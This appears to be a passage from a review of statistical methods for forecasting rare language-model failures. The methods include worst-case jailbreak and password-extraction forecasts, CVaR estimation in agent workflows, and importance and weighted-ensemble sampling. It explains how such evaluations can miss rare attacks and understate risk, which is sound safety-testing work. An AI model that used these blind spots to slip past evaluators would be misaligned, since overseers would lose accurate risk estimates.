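Suppose one prompt in 3,000 contains a jailbreak that works 95% of the time. There is a 90% chance that a set of 300 evaluation prompts would not include it, but 30,000 deployment prompts almost certainly would. If the evaluation missed it, the testers would still forecast a success rate of about 22% for the worst deployment prompt, and the true value of 95% would be above the forecast's entire interval. Fitting a different curve to the ten highest scores would not help, because none of those scores would come from a prompt with the jailbreak.

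The prompts in the original experiments probably made this problem less likely. For each substance, one model wrote all 100,000 prompts from the same instructions, whereas real users have many different purposes and styles.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on more natural data, real chatbot messages marked as toxic. They defined p as the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). Both groups of prompts came from a random split of the same pool, so a change in user behaviour cannot explain the error.

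This result shows that testers cannot count on the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found. It doesn't show that the forecast is usually too low, because it comes from one dataset and a narrow definition of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the experiment on dangerous substances, because a replication would require them to release potentially dangerous material, and that experiment seems to have no independent replication.

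The forecast gets even worse when the later prompts differ in kind from the evaluation prompts. In another experiment, models had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest attack type and the later prompts came from the others, the mean squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues leave such changes to future work and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

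Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that the forecast becomes accurate, with a constraint that discourages achieving this by making the model riskier. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic messages, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of about 3. The training needs scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it is most useful to developers who make many similar forecasts. It also optimises the score that the testers rely on, and Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the result with measurements not used in the training.

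### A test with paraphrases on both sides

Angell and colleagues tested a different forecast on their 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They put 30% of the 7,725 prompts in an evaluation set and used the other 70% as the deployment set. For each threshold τ, they forecast the chance that at least one of n new prompts would have a p above it:

1 − (share of evaluation prompts with p ≤ τ)^n

They report that the forecasts were reliable at different thresholds, and show the agreement in a chart without an error figure.

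The split probably made the test too easy. Angell and colleagues describe it as random and do not mention keeping the paraphrases of a request together. If they assigned each prompt separately, the chance that a given request has no paraphrase in the evaluation set is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. Nearly every request would then have paraphrases in both sets, with about seven or eight in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set. The result is therefore evidence about new wordings of known requests. This is useful because wording strongly affects p, but it provides little evidence about requests that nobody has tried.

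The result also doesn't support the Gumbel-tail method, because the formula uses only the observed shares and doesn't extrapolate beyond the data. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, but even at that ratio the formula handles the highest scores poorly. If one of the roughly 2,300 evaluation prompts has a p above τ, the formula forecasts a 90% chance that at least one of the 5,400 deployment prompts does too, but if none does, it forecasts 0%. With a random split, the worst of all 7,725 prompts has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set, and the formula would then forecast a 0% chance of a failure probability that high.

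A harder test would keep all wordings of a request on the same side of the split. With the same proportions, the evaluation set would have about 93 requests, and the task would be to forecast the worst wording of the other 216.

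## Agent workflows: discrete results and sampling aimed at failures

A random sample contains rare failures only as often as they occur, but testers can sometimes do better by choosing where to sample. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when estimating CVaR for workflows in which a language model takes several steps, such as answering a question and then reviewing the answer. Workflow results often take only a few values, such as right, partly right and wrong, which changes how CVaR behaves.

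### CVaR when scores take only a few values

In an example from the paper, 4% of runs are worth 0, 8% are worth 0.5 and 88% are worth 1. Higher is better there, and the lowest 10% average 0.3. Subtracting each result from 1 gives harm scores, where higher is worse: 4% of runs score 1, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 0. The worst 10% consists of all the runs that score 1 and three-quarters of those that score 0.5, so CVaR at 0.9 is

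(0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.7

The boundary of the worst 10% lies inside the group that scores 0.5. If 7% or 9% of runs scored 0.5 instead of 8%, CVaR would still be 0.7. Only the share of runs that score 1 matters:

CVaR = 0.5 + 5 × (share that scores 1)

Estimating CVaR here amounts to estimating a failure rate. If 12 of 300 runs score 1, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on that share is 6.4%, which gives an upper bound of 0.82 on CVaR. This bound is valid even if the tail boundary isn't 0.5, provided the testers chose 0.5 as the cut-off in advance.

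The normal approximation can fail when the tail boundary falls exactly where the scores jump from one value to the next, which also makes quantiles of tied scores unstable. Suppose responses either pass (0) or fail (1), and the true failure rate is exactly 5%. The worst 5% are then all failures, so CVaR at 0.95 is 1. A sample with at least 5% failures gives the correct value, but a sample with fewer gives a lower one. With 300 prompts, the estimate is too low in 46% of samples, never too high, and 0.90 on average. More prompts make the errors smaller, but they all still understate the risk. The usual standard error for CVaR doesn't help, since it is zero with 16 failures and gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 1.41 with 14.

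If imperfect results are rarer than the tail share, the worst 5% contains all of them plus some perfect ones. Bourigault and colleagues prove that CVaR is then just a rescaled mean. When a perfect result scores 0,

CVaR at 0.95 = mean / 0.05

For pass-or-fail scores with a 2% failure rate, CVaR at 0.95 is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. It provides no information beyond the failure rate, and testers can get its interval by multiplying both ends of the failure rate's Clopper-Pearson interval by 20, up to a maximum of 1. For 6 failures in 300 prompts, that gives 0.15 to 0.86.

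This removes the usual reason for reporting CVaR, which is to measure severity. A model that scores 1 on 2% of prompts and a model that scores 0.5 on 4% both have a mean of 0.02 and a CVaR at 0.95 of 0.4, although the first model's failures are twice as severe. CVaR at 0.98 distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, but with 300 prompts it is estimated from only six.

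### Choosing which steps to sample

In one of the paper's experiments, a model answers a ten-option question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and states its confidence on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9. A fixed rule then uses that confidence to select a prompt to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer, for up to five more calls. Each review prompt contains the question, the latest answer and the confidence, but no history. The 90 combinations of answer and confidence, plus the opening prompt, give the workflow only 91 different prompts. Testers can send any of them directly, without waiting for a run to reach it.

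Tail-Influence Sampling uses this freedom as follows:

1. Run a pilot that samples every prompt equally often, and use the responses to model the whole workflow.
2. For each pilot response, calculate how much it shifts the estimated CVaR. If the same prompt can occur at several stages, add up its effects.
3. Take the standard deviation of these effects for each prompt. This is the prompt's influence score.
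4. Divide most of the remaining samples in proportion to the influence scores, and spread a small share equally.
5. Discard the pilot and estimate CVaR from the new samples.

A prompt with influence σ and n samples adds about σ²/n to the variance of the estimate. Suppose a workflow has two prompts with influences of 1 and 3, and the testers can run 400 samples. Splitting the samples equally gives a variance of 1/200 + 9/200 = 0.05, while splitting them in proportion to influence gives 1/100 + 9/300 = 0.04. The statistician Jerzy Neyman described the proportional rule in 1934.

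The gain is larger when a few prompts account for most of the influence, but testers have to estimate the influence scores, and estimates from a short pilot can be badly wrong. Bourigault and colleagues tested this on an artificial workflow with ten prompts. When only one prompt affected CVaR, their method's squared error was 0.22 times that of equal sampling, at 100 samples per prompt. When all ten mattered equally, it was 5.4 times that of equal sampling. In that version each prompt produced the worst result 1% of the time, and a pilot of 40 responses misses such a result 67% of the time. The prompt then appears to have no influence and gets few further samples.

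As a safeguard, a variant, the anchored method, averages two allocations, one based on influence and one based on how often the workflow visits each prompt. Each prompt gets at least half of its share under either allocation, and in large samples the squared error is at most twice the lowest possible. For the model GLM-4-32B on MMLU-Pro with six calls, the method without the safeguard had 1.77 times the squared error of equal sampling, while the anchored method had 0.065 times. The anchored method can still fail on a prompt that the workflow rarely visits and whose influence the pilot underestimates.

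### Results on a grid game, MMLU-Pro and FinQA

CliffWalking is a standard simulated task in which a player crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff. With an average of 400 samples for each combination of position and move, the method's mean squared error was 41% lower than that of sampling in proportion to visits, and 76% lower than that of complete runs using the same amount of simulation. The root mean squared error, which is in the same units as CVaR, was 23% and 51% lower, respectively.

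On MMLU-Pro, the anchored method had clearly lower error than a similar allocation aimed at the mean in 23 of 24 settings (six models with four sample sizes each). Its squared error was 3% to 24% lower. These settings used a scoring rule that penalised confident mistakes heavily. With a more conventional rule, the anchored method did better in 11 of 18 settings, and there was no clear difference in the other seven.

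FinQA consists of numerical questions about real financial reports. According to the paper's abstract, the anchored method's squared error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than that of complete runs. That range applies to one small model, Phi-4-mini, in two six-call workflows with 400 samples per prompt. For the other model, Qwen3-4B, the method's squared error was about twice that of complete runs.

The allocation aimed at the mean also clearly beat the anchored method in nine of the 12 six-call settings on FinQA, and was clearly worse in none. In a three-call version, tail influence and mean influence gave identical allocations for about half of the questions, which always happens when imperfect results are rarer than the tail share. Testers can use the pilot to check whether the allocations match. Bourigault and colleagues suggest using the tail-based allocation only if the two allocations place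 at least 21% of the samples differently for the median question. Following this rule gave the better allocation, or one that was not clearly worse, in 141 of 148 cases.

### Restartable steps and missing intervals

These experiments used far more than a few hundred samples per question, with an average of 400 for each of 91 prompts, or 36,400 model calls. This was feasible because each response had only 90 possible values, which let the team calculate the probabilities once and simulate the calls. The reported errors also apply only to a fixed set of 50 questions.

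The method requires testers to be able to restart each step separately, which is easy when prompts contain no history. An agent that has edited files or sent messages is harder to restart because testers would have to restore everything it changed. A long history also makes most situations unique, so testers could no longer pool samples from recurring prompts.

The guarantees are asymptotic. They assume that the workflow and its possible scores stay fixed while the number of samples grows, and that the tail boundary does not fall on a jump. Bourigault and colleagues leave guarantees for a limited budget as an open problem.

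A lower average error also does not provide a confidence interval. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, states that a point estimate of CVaR cannot establish that a system meets a risk limit. Under its procedure, testers must state a confidence level, and they must fix the loss, the tail level and the limit before they see the results. A normal-approximation interval based on the influence scores would be least reliable when the samples missed a rare, severe outcome.

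### Importance sampling

Testers can also aim at failures within a single response. Angell and colleagues did this with importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration:

estimated failure probability = average of (failure × p/q)

Here failure is 1 or 0, p is the probability that the original model gives the response, and q is the probability that the altered model does. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the altered model fails once in 10, with every kind of failure equally amplified. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model contains about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the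 time.

Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and judge errors can greatly affect the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response with a sampling weight of 1, the estimate in the example rises by 1/500, which is 20 times the true failure probability.

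A poor sampling distribution can hide failures. Suppose the original model also fails in a second way, four times in 10,000, and the altered version fails that way only once in 100,000. The true failure probability is now 0.05%. In 99.5% of samples of 500, the second kind of failure is absent and the estimate is close to 0.01%, with a 95% interval of about 0.007% to 0.013%. In the remaining samples, a single failure of the second kind has a weight of 40 and raises the estimate to about 8%. The estimate is right on average, but in nearly every sample it is about five times too low, with a narrow interval that excludes the true value. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and caution that the observed weights cannot rule it out.

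*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested Angell and colleagues' method on StrongREJECT requests from three categories. Over five runs with 1,024 samples each, the average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. This is weak evidence against the method, because the altered model hardly targeted failures in this test. In two of the categories, it gave harmful responses less often than the original model (2.3% against 2.6%, and 1.9% against 3.8%). Failures this common can also be estimated without importance sampling.

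In Liu and colleagues' other test, on a small story-writing model, the method's estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. They then reused the samples with a broader definition of failure, which raised the true rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. The new estimate was 58% too low because the altered model was aimed at the original kind of failure and rarely produced the newly included ones. Testers who broaden their definition of failure should therefore draw new samples.

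Liu and colleagues' own method samples only the original model. It pauses many responses partway, copies some that seem likely to end in failure, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to keep the total probability the same. Under the broader definition, three of its four versions gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. The estimate is right on average however the testers choose which responses to copy, but a poor choice can make individual runs unreliable. In a test on a failure with a probability of about one in 80,000, a version that grouped responses at random gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

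Average squared error is a poor measure for comparing such methods. Yang and colleagues point out that a limited number of repetitions can miss the rare, large errors that dominate this average, so they report how far estimates are from the truth in 95% of runs. Squared error also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a measure that testers can adjust to penalise one more than the other.
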